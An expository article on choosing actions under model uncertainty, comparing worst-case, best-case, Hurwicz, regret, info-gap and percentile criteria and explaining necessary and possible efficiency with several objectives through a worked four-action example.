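# Choosing actions when the model is uncertain: worst-case and best-case criteria with several objectives

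## Outcome sets and the two questions asked of an action

Decision-making under model uncertainty is the problem of choosing an action without knowing how actions lead to results. A structural engineer picks the cross-section of a beam without knowing exactly how stiff the material will be. A central bank sets an inflation target while economists still disagree about how inflation affects unemployment. In each case, the decision maker has several possible models of how the world works, the evidence does not show which is right, and the same choice turns out well under one model and badly under another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. Statisticians, operations researchers, control engineers and machine learning researchers have their own versions of the problem.

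Two kinds of test for an action are common in this literature. A robust criterion depends on what holds under every account that may be true, which in practice means the worst case, while an existential criterion depends on what holds under at least one of them, the best case. A robust criterion suits anyone who needs a guarantee. The reason to use an existential criterion is less obvious, and it is that someone who never tries a doubtful action never learns much about it.

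### Actions, models and outcomes

An *action* is one of the alternatives open to the decision maker, or agent. A *model* is one complete hypothesis about how actions lead to outcomes: fix the action and the model, and the outcome follows. One model is true, and the agent does not know which. The *plausible set*, written M, contains the models that neither evidence nor assumption has ruled out. Depending on the field, papers also call it an uncertainty set, a scenario set or a confidence set. If f(a, m) stands for the outcome of action a under model m, then the *outcome set* of a is

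F(a) = { f(a, m) : m in M },

that is, all the outcomes the action can have, one for each model.

Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, follows the statistician Abraham Wald and starts from a set of actions, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives a consequence for each pair of action and state. The agent cannot control the state and must choose an action first, then sees the consequence but not always the state. A gambler who bets on a draw from an urn learns the state by seeing the ball, but a central bank that sees inflation and unemployment may still not know which kind of economy produced them.

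An outcome often consists of more than one number. Chlumsky-Harttmann (2024), in *Robust Multi-Objective Optimization*, gives the example of a driver who wants a route that is quick and saves energy, but must choose one without knowing the traffic or the weather. Each such quantity is an *objective*. Chlumsky-Harttmann minimises travel time and energy use; here larger is always better, so costs have a minus sign and the inequalities are reversed. One outcome *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, (5,6) dominates (5,5), but neither (6,4) nor (5,5) dominates the other. Dominance does not measure how much of one objective is worth giving up for another.

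### Chance within a model, doubt about the model

The result can be uncertain even when the model is known. In an example of Marinacci's, the local football team wins with probability 1/5 if it rains, 1/2 if it is cloudy and 7/10 if it is sunny. Each kind of weather corresponds to a model. A bet that pays one euro on a home win is worth 0.20, 0.50 or 0.70 euros on average, and these averages make up its outcome set. A reliable forecast of rain would remove the doubt about the model, but whether the team wins would still be uncertain, with probability 1/5.

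When a model includes chance, f(a, m) is an expected value. Cialenco and Kováčová (2024), in *Vector-valued robust stochastic control*, do the same with several objectives, computing a vector of expected losses for each candidate probability law. A guarantee of "at least 0.20 under every model" therefore applies to the average, and a bettor who has it can still collect nothing if the team loses.

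An agent with probabilities for the weather could also average across the models to get a single number for each action, but that number would hide how much the models disagree. A slight variation on another of Marinacci's examples shows this with two plausible sets for the same event. The "split" set has two models, one that makes the event certain and one that makes it impossible. The "narrow" set has many models, all of which put the probability very close to 1/2, evenly on either side. With equal weights on the models, the average probability is 1/2 for both sets. Yet a one-euro bet on the event has the outcome set {0, 1} with the split set, and only values close to 0.5 with the narrow one. Asking what holds under every model and what holds under some model distinguishes the two cases.

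Plausible sets often come from experts who disagree. Marinacci describes a 70-year-old smoker, John, who consults five online medical sources about his risk of a heart attack in the next ten years and gets 25, 27, 25, 53 and 50 per cent. His risk is at least 25 per cent on all five estimates and at least 50 per cent on two of them.

All five could be wrong. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, separate risk within a model, ambiguity about which model to use, and misspecification, meaning doubt about whether the list includes the correct model. They also designed an experiment to measure people's attitudes to each layer separately. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), the last two differ in the agent's stance. An agent who faces only ambiguity is willing to commit to the list as adequate, but an agent who fears misspecification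 is not. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, address misspecification by including models outside the list in the worst-case calculation, with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. Without such a remedy, a guarantee for "every model" covers only the models in the plausible set, so it may fail if the correct model is not among them.

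### Four actions under three models

The rest of the discussion uses a small example with two objectives, three models and four actions. Each cell gives the outcome as a pair of values, one for each objective.

| Action | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5,5) | (5,5) | (5,5) |
| B | (9,8) | (2,3) | (4,4) |
| C | (6,4) | (4,6) | (5,6) |
| D | (4,4) | (3,4) | (4,3) |

The rows give the outcome sets:

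- F(A) = {(5,5)}
- F(B) = {(9,8), (2,3), (4,4)}
- F(C) = {(6,4), (4,6), (5,6)}
- F(D) = {(4,4), (3,4), (4,3)}

A's outcome set has a single member, so doubt about the model doesn't affect A's outcome. Marinacci calls such an action "crisp", meaning that its expected utility is the same under every model the agent takes seriously.

A dominates D under all three models, so an agent can discard D in favour of A without knowing which model is true. B dominates the other three actions under m1, but all three dominate it under m2, and under m3 it beats only D, and only on the second objective. C is better than A on one objective and worse on the other under m1 and m2, and it dominates A under m3. No action is best under all three models, and Chlumsky-Harttmann notes that an uncertain problem usually has no solution that is optimal in all scenarios.

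A and D are compared one model at a time, within each column. The outcome sets alone are not always enough for this comparison, because they do not record which outcome occurs under which model. Two actions can have identical outcome sets even though each is better than the other under some model, as can happen when one action's row is a reordering of the other's.

### The minimum means "every", the maximum means "some"

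Take one objective and a threshold t. Then

- the smallest value of f(a, m) over M is at least t exactly when f(a, m) ≥ t for every m in M;
- the largest value of f(a, m) over M is at least t exactly when f(a, m) ≥ t for some m in M.

The smallest value is at least t exactly when the value under every model is at least t, because the smallest is one of the values and none lies below it. The largest value is at least t exactly when the value under some model is at least t, because the largest is one of the values and none lies above it. For example, on its first objective B gives 9 under m1, 2 under m2 and 4 under the third model. "At least 2" therefore holds under every model, "at least 3" fails under m2, and "at least 9" holds under some model, since it holds under m1.

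(With infinitely many models a maximum may not exist. If the values are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, their least upper bound is 1 and no model gives 1. The "every" equivalence survives with the greatest lower bound in place of the minimum. The "some" equivalence survives for strict inequalities only: the least upper bound exceeds t exactly when some model gives more than t.)

Chlumsky-Harttmann uses the robust half of this to rewrite the problem of minimising the worst cost as one of minimising a number y such that the cost is at most y in every scenario. When larger values are better, an action's worst result is the largest value t that it reaches under every model, and its best result is the largest t that it reaches under some model. The maximin rule ranks actions by their worst result, and the maximax rule ranks them by their best.

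The two questions also require different kinds of proof. In *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity*, Horáček, Hladík and Černý (2016) consider matrices whose entries can lie anywhere within given intervals, and ask whether some choice of entries makes the matrix singular (not invertible). One singular matrix proves that the answer is yes and refutes the opposite claim, that every choice gives an invertible matrix. Proving the opposite claim requires an argument that covers every choice. Each question is the other's negation in the sense that "not every model gives at least t" means the same as "some model gives less than t".

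With two objectives, "every" can still be checked one objective at a time. C gives at least 4 on each objective under every model, so it gives at least (4,4) under every model. No model produces (4,4), because the low value on the first objective comes from m2 and the low value on the second from m1. Cialenco and Kováčová point out that a worst case assembled like this will often correspond to no model, and they call it an idealised scenario.

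Unlike a claim about every model, a claim about some model cannot be checked one objective at a time, because the same model must satisfy it on all objectives. C reaches 6 on the first objective under m1 and 6 on the second under m2 and m3, but no single model gives (6,6).

Evidence moves the two answers closer together. Chlumsky-Harttmann observes that removing scenarios can only shrink an outcome set, so its minimum cannot fall and its maximum cannot rise. Ruling out m2 raises B's lowest value on the first objective from 2 to 4, while ruling out m1 instead lowers its highest value from 9 to 4. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) illustrates the limit of this process with an urn whose marbles have unknown payoffs. Once the agent has learned all the payoffs, the ambiguity is gone and ordinary risk remains.

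### The order of "every" and "some"

Once the choice of action enters the sentence, word order starts to matter. Compare:

- There is an action that gives at least 6 on the second objective under every model.
- For every model there is an action that gives at least 6 on the second objective.

The second sentence is true of the table because B is good under m1, with 8, and C is good under m2 and m3. The first sentence is false because A never exceeds 5, B drops to 3, C drops to 4 and D never exceeds 4. The first sentence would imply the second, since an action that is good under every model is available whichever model is true. The second does not imply the first, because the good action may change with the model. In that case, an agent who does not know the model does not know which action to take.

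If the agent commits now, the most it can guarantee on the second objective is 5, by choosing A. If it were told the true model before choosing, it could guarantee 6. On the first objective, both figures are 5. The guarantee from committing now is never larger than the guarantee from knowing the model first, and minimax theorems, the first of which John von Neumann proved in 1928, give conditions under which the two are equal. When both words are "some", their order makes no difference, so "some action reaches 9 under some model" means the same as "under some model, some action reaches 9".

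The weaker sentence is the right one for an agent who can wait. In a two-stage problem, some decisions come before the facts are known and others after. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) requires the early decisions to leave, for every scenario, a later decision that makes the whole plan feasible. *A Machine Learning Approach to Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) explains that this leads to better values than committing to everything in advance because the later decisions can respond to what happened. However, *Robust Market Equilibria under Uncertain Cost* (2021) proves that in its setting, with uncertain costs, waiting does not improve the robust value if the set of possible decisions is compact (closed and bounded, in the usual case).

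### A guarantee and a prospect

An agent who must commit to one action in the table faces an awkward choice between A and B. A guarantees at least (5,5) under all three models. B achieves (9,8) under m1 but is worse than A on both objectives under the other two models. An agent who asks only what holds under every model therefore has no reason to try B, although asking what holds under some model would reveal the (9,8) outcome. D has neither advantage, because its best outcome under any model is (4,4), which is worse than what A guarantees.

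We can't infer how likely m1 is, or what will happen, from the presence of (9,8) in B's outcome set. A claim about "some" case can be a guarantee when the cases are ones the decision maker can choose between. Hladík (2014), in *Robust optimal solutions in interval linear programming with forall-exists quantifiers*, considers a transport plan in which unit costs may be off by 10 per cent, some connections may fail, and supplies and demands can be adjusted by up to 10 per cent. The plan counts as robust if, for every combination of costs and connections, some allowed adjustment of supplies and demands keeps it optimal. In the worked example, the plan that is best for the central estimates is not robust, but one that ships somewhat less is.

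Hladík calls those tolerances reserves, which a planner can use if necessary. An agent who picks B has no such reserve, because picking B does not let the agent pick m1. If m2 is the true model, the agent gets (2,3), even though B gives (9,8) under some plausible model.

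## One objective: worst case, best case and the rules between them

The choice between A's guarantee and B's prospect is easier to study with a single objective. On the first objective alone, the four actions have these values:

| Action | m1 | m2 | m3 | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
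| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last column belongs to a rule of Leonard Savage's, explained below.

### Worst case, best case and a weighted mixture

Abraham Wald brought the maximin rule into statistics in the 1940s, adapting it from John von Neumann's theory of games. The rule scores each action by its worst case, min over m in M of f(a, m), and picks the action with the highest score, which here is A with 5. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that Wald cast Nature as a second player, and that the decision maker plays safe by treating Nature as an adversary. But the weather, unlike an opponent in such a game, gains nothing from the decision maker's loss. Maximin makes more sense as a way to guarantee a minimum payoff. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) defend it on those terms, contrasting cautious choice, which tries to avoid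 disastrous outcomes, with rational choice, which looks for a best action.

Maximin can give up large gains under some models for a slightly better worst case. If B were worth a million under m1 and m3 and 4.99 under m2, maximin would still choose A, whose worst value is 5. Because the rule considers only each action's worst value, it also ranks A equal to an action worth 5, 8 and 8.

With infinitely many models, maximin can even accept every action when each is worse than some other action under every model. In an example from Mosquera and colleagues, actions a and models m are whole numbers, and the payoff is arctan(a − m). Raising a by one raises the payoff under every model. But for every a, the payoff falls towards −π/2 as m grows, so all actions have the same worst case and maximin accepts them all.

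Maximax scores each action by its best outcome instead of its worst, so it chooses B, with a score of 9. For a single choice, there is little reason to use it other than a preference for the best possible outcome. The case for it is stronger when the decision maker will choose again, because trying B is a way to find out whether m1 is true.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, proposed a compromise in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission. His score is a weighted average of the two extremes,

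H(a) = β × (best value of a) + (1 − β) × (worst value of a),

with a fixed β between 0 and 1. (Papers disagree about which extreme gets the letter α, so β here is always the weight on the best case.) Setting β to 0 gives maximin and setting it to 1 gives maximax. In the example, A scores 5 whatever β is, B scores 2 + 7β and C scores 4 + 2β. B overtakes A when 2 + 7β exceeds 5, which happens once β passes 3/7. C never wins. It needs a β above 1/2 to beat A, and by then B is ahead of both.

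A decision maker can find a value for β by imagining an action worth 1 under one model and 0 under another, then deciding what certain amount x would be just as good. The action scores β and the certain amount scores x, so β = x. Someone who settles on 3/8 should choose A in the example, since 3/8 is below 3/7.

### Regret

Savage's rule of 1951 compares each action with what the decision maker could have had. Sinn (1980) credits Jürg Niehans with the same principle in 1948. The hindsight regret of an action under a model is the gap between the best value available under that model and the value of the action:

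R(a, m) = (max over b of f(b, m)) − f(a, m).

The minimax regret rule chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. The best available values in the example are 9, 5 and 5, so A's regrets are 4, 0 and 0, B's are 0, 3 and 1, C's are 3, 1 and 0, and D's are 5, 2 and 1. B and C tie at 3, and A, the maximin choice, comes third. If the decision maker may randomise and judges a lottery by its average, choosing A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7 does better than choosing B or C outright, because the expected regret never exceeds 12/7.

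The argument for regret is that an unavoidable loss should not affect the choice. Suppose the decision maker loses 10 if m1 is true, whatever action they take. The values under m1 become −5, −1, −4 and −6. Each is now the worst value for its action, so the maximin choice changes from A to B, even though the loss is the same for every action. The minimax regret choice stays the same, because the loss lowers the best available value and the achieved value by the same amount.

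Regret has a similar weakness. Adding a fifth action E, worth 1, 9 and 1, raises the best available value under m2 from 5 to 9. The largest regrets become 4 for A, 7 for B, 5 for C, 6 for D and 8 for E, so the rule now selects A. Adding E changed the decision even though E is the worst of the five by the rule's own measure.

Comparing actions two at a time would remove the influence of a third, but it can produce a cycle. For example, three actions might be worth (6,3,0), (0,6,3) and (3,0,6) in three possible states. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, because in each pair the winner's largest regret is 3 and the loser's is 6. The statistician Herman Chernoff also objected in 1954 that nobody had shown that differences in utility measure regret. A drop from 5 to 3 may not cause the same regret as a drop from 11 to 9.

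### Milnor's axioms

Each example so far tests one rule against one intuition. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum and later a book chapter (1954), compares the rules systematically by listing properties that a rule might satisfy. One of these rules is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all models as equally likely and takes the plain average. In the example, it gives A, B and C the same score of 5.

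All the rules have five of the properties. They rank every action without cycles. Relabelling actions or models makes no difference to them, which is the symmetry axiom. An action that is better under every model ranks higher. Small changes in the values do not cause a sudden reversal of a strict ranking, and neither does a change in the unit or zero point of the scale. The disagreements concern four others:

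| Axiom | What it requires | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | Adding an action leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every action's value under one model changes nothing | Maximin, maximax, Hurwicz |
| Column duplication | Listing the same model twice changes nothing | Equal weights |
| Convexity | A fair coin toss between two equally ranked actions is no worse than either | Maximax, and Hurwicz with any weight on the best case |

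The fifth action, E, shows the first failure, and the charge of 10 shows the second. The third appears when a model is listed twice. If m1 is listed twice, the average for B rises to 6 and B wins. If m2 is listed twice instead, B falls to 4.25 and C to 4.75, so A wins. The choice under equal weights therefore depends on how the list is drawn up.

To test convexity, suppose one action is worth 1 under m1 only and another is worth 1 under m2 only, with both worth 0 otherwise. A Hurwicz score gives each action β. A coin toss between them is worth 1/2 on average under m1 and m2 and 0 under m3, so it scores only β/2, even though it will end in one of the two actions. A defender can reply that an optimist values anticipating a large prize, and that the toss dilutes this anticipation. That reply seems to describe wishful thinking more than defend it. A maximin decision maker, by contrast, often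 gains from randomising. If m1 and m2 are the only models, each action guarantees 0, while the toss guarantees an average of 1/2.

No rule satisfies every axiom on the list. Milnor proved that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity, but it fails column duplication. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates Milnor's results. Only rules in the Hurwicz family satisfy ordering, symmetry, domination, continuity, row adjunction, column duplication and linearity. Replacing linearity with convexity leaves only maximin. The decision maker has to choose which axiom to give up, and that choice largely determines the rule.

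Symmetry restricts how a rule treats two states only if payoffs can be swapped between them. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, consider a firm that faces either a recession or a boom, where every possible payoff in a recession lies below every possible payoff in a boom. No swap is possible between these states, so Milnor's axioms for maximin also allow a rule that ranks actions only by their worst payoff in the boom. When the payoff ranges overlap, Puppe and Schlag show that maximin is the only rule that satisfies the axioms together with an extra one about mixing in a constant payoff.

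### Why only the extremes can matter

Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz score ignore every value between the worst and the best. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) give a reason for this in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, first published in 1972. They take "complete ignorance" to mean that no prior knowledge singles out any state of nature, and they do not assume a fixed list of states.

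In Maskin's statement of the theorem, a rule must meet four conditions. Its ranking of two actions does not depend on which other actions are available. If it chooses an action, it also chooses any action that is at least as good under every model. Relabeling does not change the ranking, and neither does merging duplicate models. A rule meets all four conditions exactly when it ranks actions by their worst and best values alone and never ranks an action lower because one of those values increased.

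*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives a short proof for three models. B's values, in ascending order, are 2, 4 and 9, and the proof is meant to show that the 4 is irrelevant.

1. With two models, an action worth (9,2) ranks level with one worth (2,9), because only the labels differ.
2. Split the second model into two copies. The actions become (9,2,2) and (2,9,9), and they still rank level, because duplicates do not matter.
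3. Reordering turns (9,2,2) into (2,2,9). So (2,2,9) and (2,9,9) rank level.
4. Under each model, (2,4,9) is at least as good as (2,2,9) and no better than (2,9,9). It lies between two actions of equal rank, so it has that rank too.

Any other number from 2 to 9 could replace the 4. The theorem does not specify how to combine the two extremes. It allows the Hurwicz scores, and also a rule that ranks by the worst value and uses the best value to break ties. It excludes minimax regret, which depends on the list of actions, and equal weighting, which depends on the list of models.

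Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, reach a similar result when the decision maker knows only each action's outcome set and cannot list any states. Instead of symmetry and merging, they use the axiom that if every outcome of one action is at least as good as every outcome of another, adding the same extra outcome to both sets does not make the first action worse than the second. A strict version of this axiom rules out plain maximin and plain maximax, because each ignores one of the extremes, but keeps the tie-breaking rules and the Hurwicz scores with β strictly between 0 and 1.

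### Should duplicate models count once?

Step 3 of the proof is hard to accept because it ranks two actions equally even though the first is never worse than the second and is better under one model. The first action is worth 9 under two of the three models, while the second is worth 9 under only one.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turns this discomfort into an impossibility theorem. No rule can satisfy symmetry, transitivity, independence from added actions and the merging of duplicates while also ranking one action strictly above another whenever it is never worse and is better under at least one model. The proof follows the first three steps above and concludes that two actions rank equally even though one dominates the other. Pettigrew noticed the same conflict independently.

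Maximin and Hurwicz avoid it by violating the stronger dominance requirement. A common repair is to delete dominated actions before applying either rule, but this makes the choice between two actions depend again on which other actions are available. If the only actions are (2,2,9) and (9,9,2), the repaired rule accepts both. If (2,9,9) is added, the rule drops (2,2,9), which the new action dominates, and still accepts (9,9,2).

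Gustafsson instead gives up merging. The standard objection to equal weights is that they depend on an arbitrary listing of the states, and Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule has this problem. The economist Ken Binmore takes the opposite side, asking why someone who knows nothing about the states should treat two copies of one state as two equally probable states. Gustafsson suggests counting two states as different only when some possible action has different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably produce a huge number of states.

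Whether to count matching estimates only once seems to depend on where the models came from. John, the smoker who consulted five medical sources, got an estimate of 25 per cent from two of them. Counting that estimate once loses nothing if both sources copied the same study, but if they followed different groups of patients, their agreement is evidence that merging them would discard. In the second case, John is no longer completely ignorant, so the argument for looking only at extremes does not apply to him. Few real decisions involve the complete ignorance the theorem requires, so the theorem is a weak reason to ignore the middle of an outcome set.

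Several rules also use the values between the worst and the best. The lexicographic version of maximin compares worst values first, then second-worst values if those tie, and so on. Pettigrew, in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), sorts an action's values from lowest to highest and gives each rank its own weight. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, B scores 4.25, C scores 4.75 and A scores 5. If no weight is zero, an action always scores higher than any action it dominates.

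However, one of the axioms offered for this rule needs correcting. Under this axiom, if actions a and b rank equally, and c and d rank equally, then a + c and b + d, added value by value, also rank equally. By symmetry, (0,1) and (1,0) rank equally, so adding (0,1) to both would make (0,2) and (1,1) rank equally, which forces equal weights. The axiom must be restricted to actions whose values rise and fall together across the models.

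### Robustness and opportuneness

So far the plausible set has been fixed. An engineer may instead have a best estimate and no idea how wrong it is. Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for this situation. It replaces M with a family of nested sets M(h), where h is the size of the error and M(0) contains only the estimate. As h grows, the set takes in more models. The decision maker names a requirement r, the least acceptable result, and perhaps also a windfall w, a result much better than expected. Then

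- the *robustness* of an action is the largest h for which f(a, m) ≥ r under every m in M(h);
- the *opportuneness* of an action is the smallest h for which f(a, m) ≥ w under some m in M(h).

High robustness is good because the action can withstand a large error. A low opportuneness value is good because a small error in the right direction is enough to produce the windfall.

Suppose action X is worth 5 ± h and action Y is worth 6 ± 2h. Y has the higher estimated value but is twice as sensitive to h. If the requirement is 3, X is safe as long as 5 − h is at least 3, which gives a robustness of 2. Y is safe as long as 6 − 2h is at least 3, which gives a robustness of 1.5, so X is more robust. If the windfall is 8, X can reach it only when h is at least 3, while Y can reach it once h is at least 1, so Y is more opportune.

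A stricter requirement changes the first of these comparisons. At a requirement of 5, X has no robustness, because any error could push it below 5, while Y can withstand an error of 0.5. At a requirement of r, X's robustness is 5 − r and Y's is (6 − r)/2, so the two are equal at r = 4. The decision maker should prefer X when r is below 4 and Y when r is between 4 and 6. Calling an action "robust" therefore means little unless the requirement is stated. Y is more opportune than X for every windfall above 5.

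The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has two objections. The first is that robustness is Wald's maximin in another form. Consider a game in which the decision maker chooses h, Nature chooses a model in M(h), and the payoff is h if the requirement holds and minus infinity if it fails. The maximin value of this game is the action's robustness.

His second, more damaging objection is that the analysis is local. It starts at the estimate and stops at the first failure, ignoring everything further out. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between −100 and 100 and the estimate is 0. One action fails only when the quantity is between 1 and 2, so its robustness is 1. Another fails whenever the quantity is more than 3 away from 0, so its robustness is 3. Yet the first action meets the requirement over 199 of the 200 units, and the second over only 6. If the estimate is little more than a guess,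 the second action is a poor choice.

Ben-Haim replies that maximin, unlike info-gap analysis, needs a worst case. Someone who cannot put a limit on h has no fixed plausible set to take a minimum over, but may still know what result they need. Between X and Y, maximin with a known h chooses Y when h is below 1 and X when h is above 1. Robustness with a known r makes the same switch at r = 4, so the two methods can agree on the action while starting from different information.

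That answers the first objection reasonably well, since two methods with the same mathematical form can still need different inputs. It does not answer the second, because a robustness figure is informative when the truth is probably near the estimate, and a decision maker who cannot say this should examine the whole range.

### From every model to nearly every model

A single implausible model can determine an action's worst case. A percentile criterion limits that model's influence by using a probability distribution over the models. The score of action a is the largest y for which f(a, m) ≥ y with probability at least p.

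*Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) applies such criteria to Markov decision processes, models of repeated choice in which each action in a state gives a reward and a probability distribution over next states. Designers usually estimate these rewards and probabilities from data, so a strategy often performs quite differently than expected. Some versions of the percentile problem can be solved efficiently, but others are intractable.

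In the example, suppose m1, m2 and m3 have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. A guarantee that must hold with certainty is still worth 5 for A, 4 for C and 2 for B. At 90 per cent, the decision maker may leave out m2, which raises C to 5, level with A, and B to 4. At 50 per cent, the guarantee can hold in m1 alone, and B leads with 9. Lowering p moves the criterion from requiring the guarantee in every model towards requiring it in some model. Outcomes in the models left out don't affect the score, so B's 90 per cent guarantee would still be 4 even if B were worth −1,000 under m2.

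A percentile needs a probability for each model, and the evidence may be too coarse to provide one. In *Robust optimization with belief functions*, Goerigk, Guillaume and colleagues (2023) attach weights to groups of models. A weight on the group {m1, m3} represents evidence that the true model is one of those two, with nothing to indicate which. The method calculates an action's Hurwicz score within each group, with larger values better, and averages these scores using the weights. The result is the ordinary Hurwicz score if all the weight is on the full plausible set, and an expected value if every group contains a single model. Equal weights on all groups of the same size give a rank-weighted average like Pettigrew's. At β = 0, the score equals the lowest expected value over all probability distributions that fit the evidence.

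Suppose a weight of 0.8 goes to {m1, m3} and the remaining 0.2 to all three models. B's cautious score, with β = 0, is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, and its hopeful score, with β = 1, is still 9. C's two scores are 4.8 and 6, and A stays at 5. A is now best when β is below 1/6, C when β is between 1/6 and 2/7, and B when β is above 2/7. Under the original Hurwicz rule, C was not the best choice at any β, but moderate evidence against m2 is enough to make it best for some values.

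## Several objectives: what efficiency means when the model is unknown

With one objective, an action's worst outcome is its smallest number, but with two objectives there may be no single worst outcome. C gives (6,4) under m1, (4,6) under m2 and (5,6) under m3. The outcome (5,6) is not the worst because it dominates (4,6), but neither (6,4) nor (4,6) dominates the other. Someone who cares mostly about the first objective would call (4,6) the worst, and someone who cares mostly about the second would say (6,4).

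Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2017) point out in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* that the worst case is well defined once the decision maker has set priorities among the objectives, but that the problem then has only one objective. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) likewise leaves it to the decision maker to define the robust maximum of a vector.

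One way around the difficulty is to keep the ordinary definition of efficiency within each model and count the models under which an action is efficient. The other is to compare whole outcome sets.

### Efficient under every model, or under at least one

Once the model is fixed, an action is efficient if no available action dominates it. Write E(m) for the set of actions that are efficient under model m. An action is

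- *necessarily efficient* if it belongs to E(m) for every m in M;
- *possibly efficient* if it belongs to E(m) for at least one m in M.

In the example, B dominates the other three actions under m1, so E(m1) = {B}. Under m2, A and C each dominate B and D but not each other, so E(m2) = {A, C}. Under m3, C dominates the other three, so E(m3) = {C}. A, B and C are therefore possibly efficient, D is not, and no action is necessarily efficient.

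Gabriel Bitran defined necessary efficiency in 1980 for linear problems whose objective coefficients lie in known intervals. In 1996, Masahiro Inuiguchi and Masatoshi Sakawa studied both necessary and possible efficiency, allowed fuzzy coefficients as well, and gave a test for possible efficiency. Jonas Ide and Anita Schöbel studied both ideas in 2016 for general problems with several objectives, calling them "highly robust" and "flimsily robust" efficiency. The two literatures have overlapped little, but *Characterization of Highly Robust Solutions in Multi-Objective Programming in Banach Spaces* (Rahimi and Soleimani-damaneh, 2025) credits Bitran with the definition.

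With a single objective, a necessarily efficient action must be optimal under every model, which is far more than maximin requires, so such actions are rare. They are less rare with several objectives, because one action can dominate another only if it does at least as well on all of them. A necessarily efficient action is guaranteed to exist if some objective does not depend on the model and exactly one action is best on that objective. For example, a driver may know the length of every route but not the travel times. If one route is shorter than all the others, no other route can dominate it, whatever the traffic. But this is only a weak reason to recommend the shortest route, since it could also be the slowest under every model.

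Rahimi and Soleimani-damaneh give an example in which the agent picks a number x between −1 and 1. With the signs turned round so that larger is better, the objectives are

−(1 − u)x and vx − x²,

where u can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 and v anything from 0 to 1. They show that x = 0 is necessarily efficient. It gives (0,0) under every model, while a positive x lowers the first objective and a negative x lowers the second.

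We can classify every other choice in the same way. The first objective always falls as x rises, and the second rises until x = v/2 and then falls, so the efficient choices for a given v are those from −1 to v/2. Choices from −1 to 0 are efficient for every v, which makes them necessarily efficient. Choices above 0 and up to 1/2 are only possibly efficient, and choices above 1/2 are never efficient.

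Evidence that rules out a model can only enlarge the set of necessarily efficient actions and shrink the set of possibly efficient ones. If the agent learns that m1 is false, C becomes necessarily efficient, A remains possibly efficient, and B is no longer possibly efficient. When only one model is left, the two properties are the same.

### How much error an efficient action can withstand

Suppose an agent has a best estimate of each objective, and the true objective may differ from it by a linear term, or tilt. Rahimi and Soleimani-damaneh relate necessary efficiency in this setting to a property of the estimates alone. An action is *isolated* with constant L if every alternative at distance d from it is worse by at least L × d on at least one estimated objective. A tilt with slope less than L changes the difference between the two actions by less than L × d, so the alternative is still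 worse on that objective. An isolated action is therefore necessarily efficient for all tilts with slope less than L.

They also prove a converse. If the plausible tilts include one of slope L in the direction of each alternative, every necessarily efficient action is isolated with constant L. L is therefore a measure of robustness much like Ben-Haim's, since it is the size of the error an action can withstand before it stops being efficient.

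Some actions that look efficient on the best estimate cannot withstand any tilt. Suppose the agent chooses a point in a disc of radius 1 and wants both coordinates to be large. The top of the disc, (0,1), is efficient. But a step of 0.1 along the edge to the right raises the first coordinate by about 0.1 and lowers the second by only about 0.005. If the second objective also rewards movement to the right, even at a rate of 0.1 per unit, the step improves both objectives. Rahimi and Soleimani-damaneh prove a general version of this: if every possible direction of movement has a plausible tilt that favours it on all objectives, an action with such a lopsided rate of exchange cannot be necessarily efficient. (The result needs some further conditions on the objectives and on the set of actions.)

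When the same set of tilts is plausible for every objective, it is enough to check models that give every objective the same tilt. If a rival dominates when the objectives have different tilts, it also dominates when they all have the tilt that helps it most.

### Checking the two properties

For a short list of actions and models, both properties are easy to check by comparing the actions in each column of the table. Checking them takes more work when the actions form a continuum or are policies in a Markov decision process with several rewards.

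Consider a linear problem in which an action is a list of numbers x, the constraints are linear, and each objective is a weighted total of these numbers with coefficients that lie in intervals. If the coefficients are known, x is efficient exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the objectives with all weights positive. In such a sum, the number x_j has the coefficient

λ₁c₁ⱼ + λ₂c₂ⱼ + …,

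where the λs are the weights and the cs are the uncertain coefficients. For fixed weights, this total can take any value between the one with all the cs at their lower ends and the one with all the cs at their upper ends. A test for possible efficiency can therefore treat the weights and the totals as unknowns, and every condition on them is linear. One linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely at large scale, settles whether x is possibly efficient.

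Necessary efficiency is harder to establish, although a single model under which another action dominates is enough to refute it. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs like this form the class co-NP. Hladík proved in 2012 that checking necessary efficiency is among the hardest problems in this class, even with one objective.

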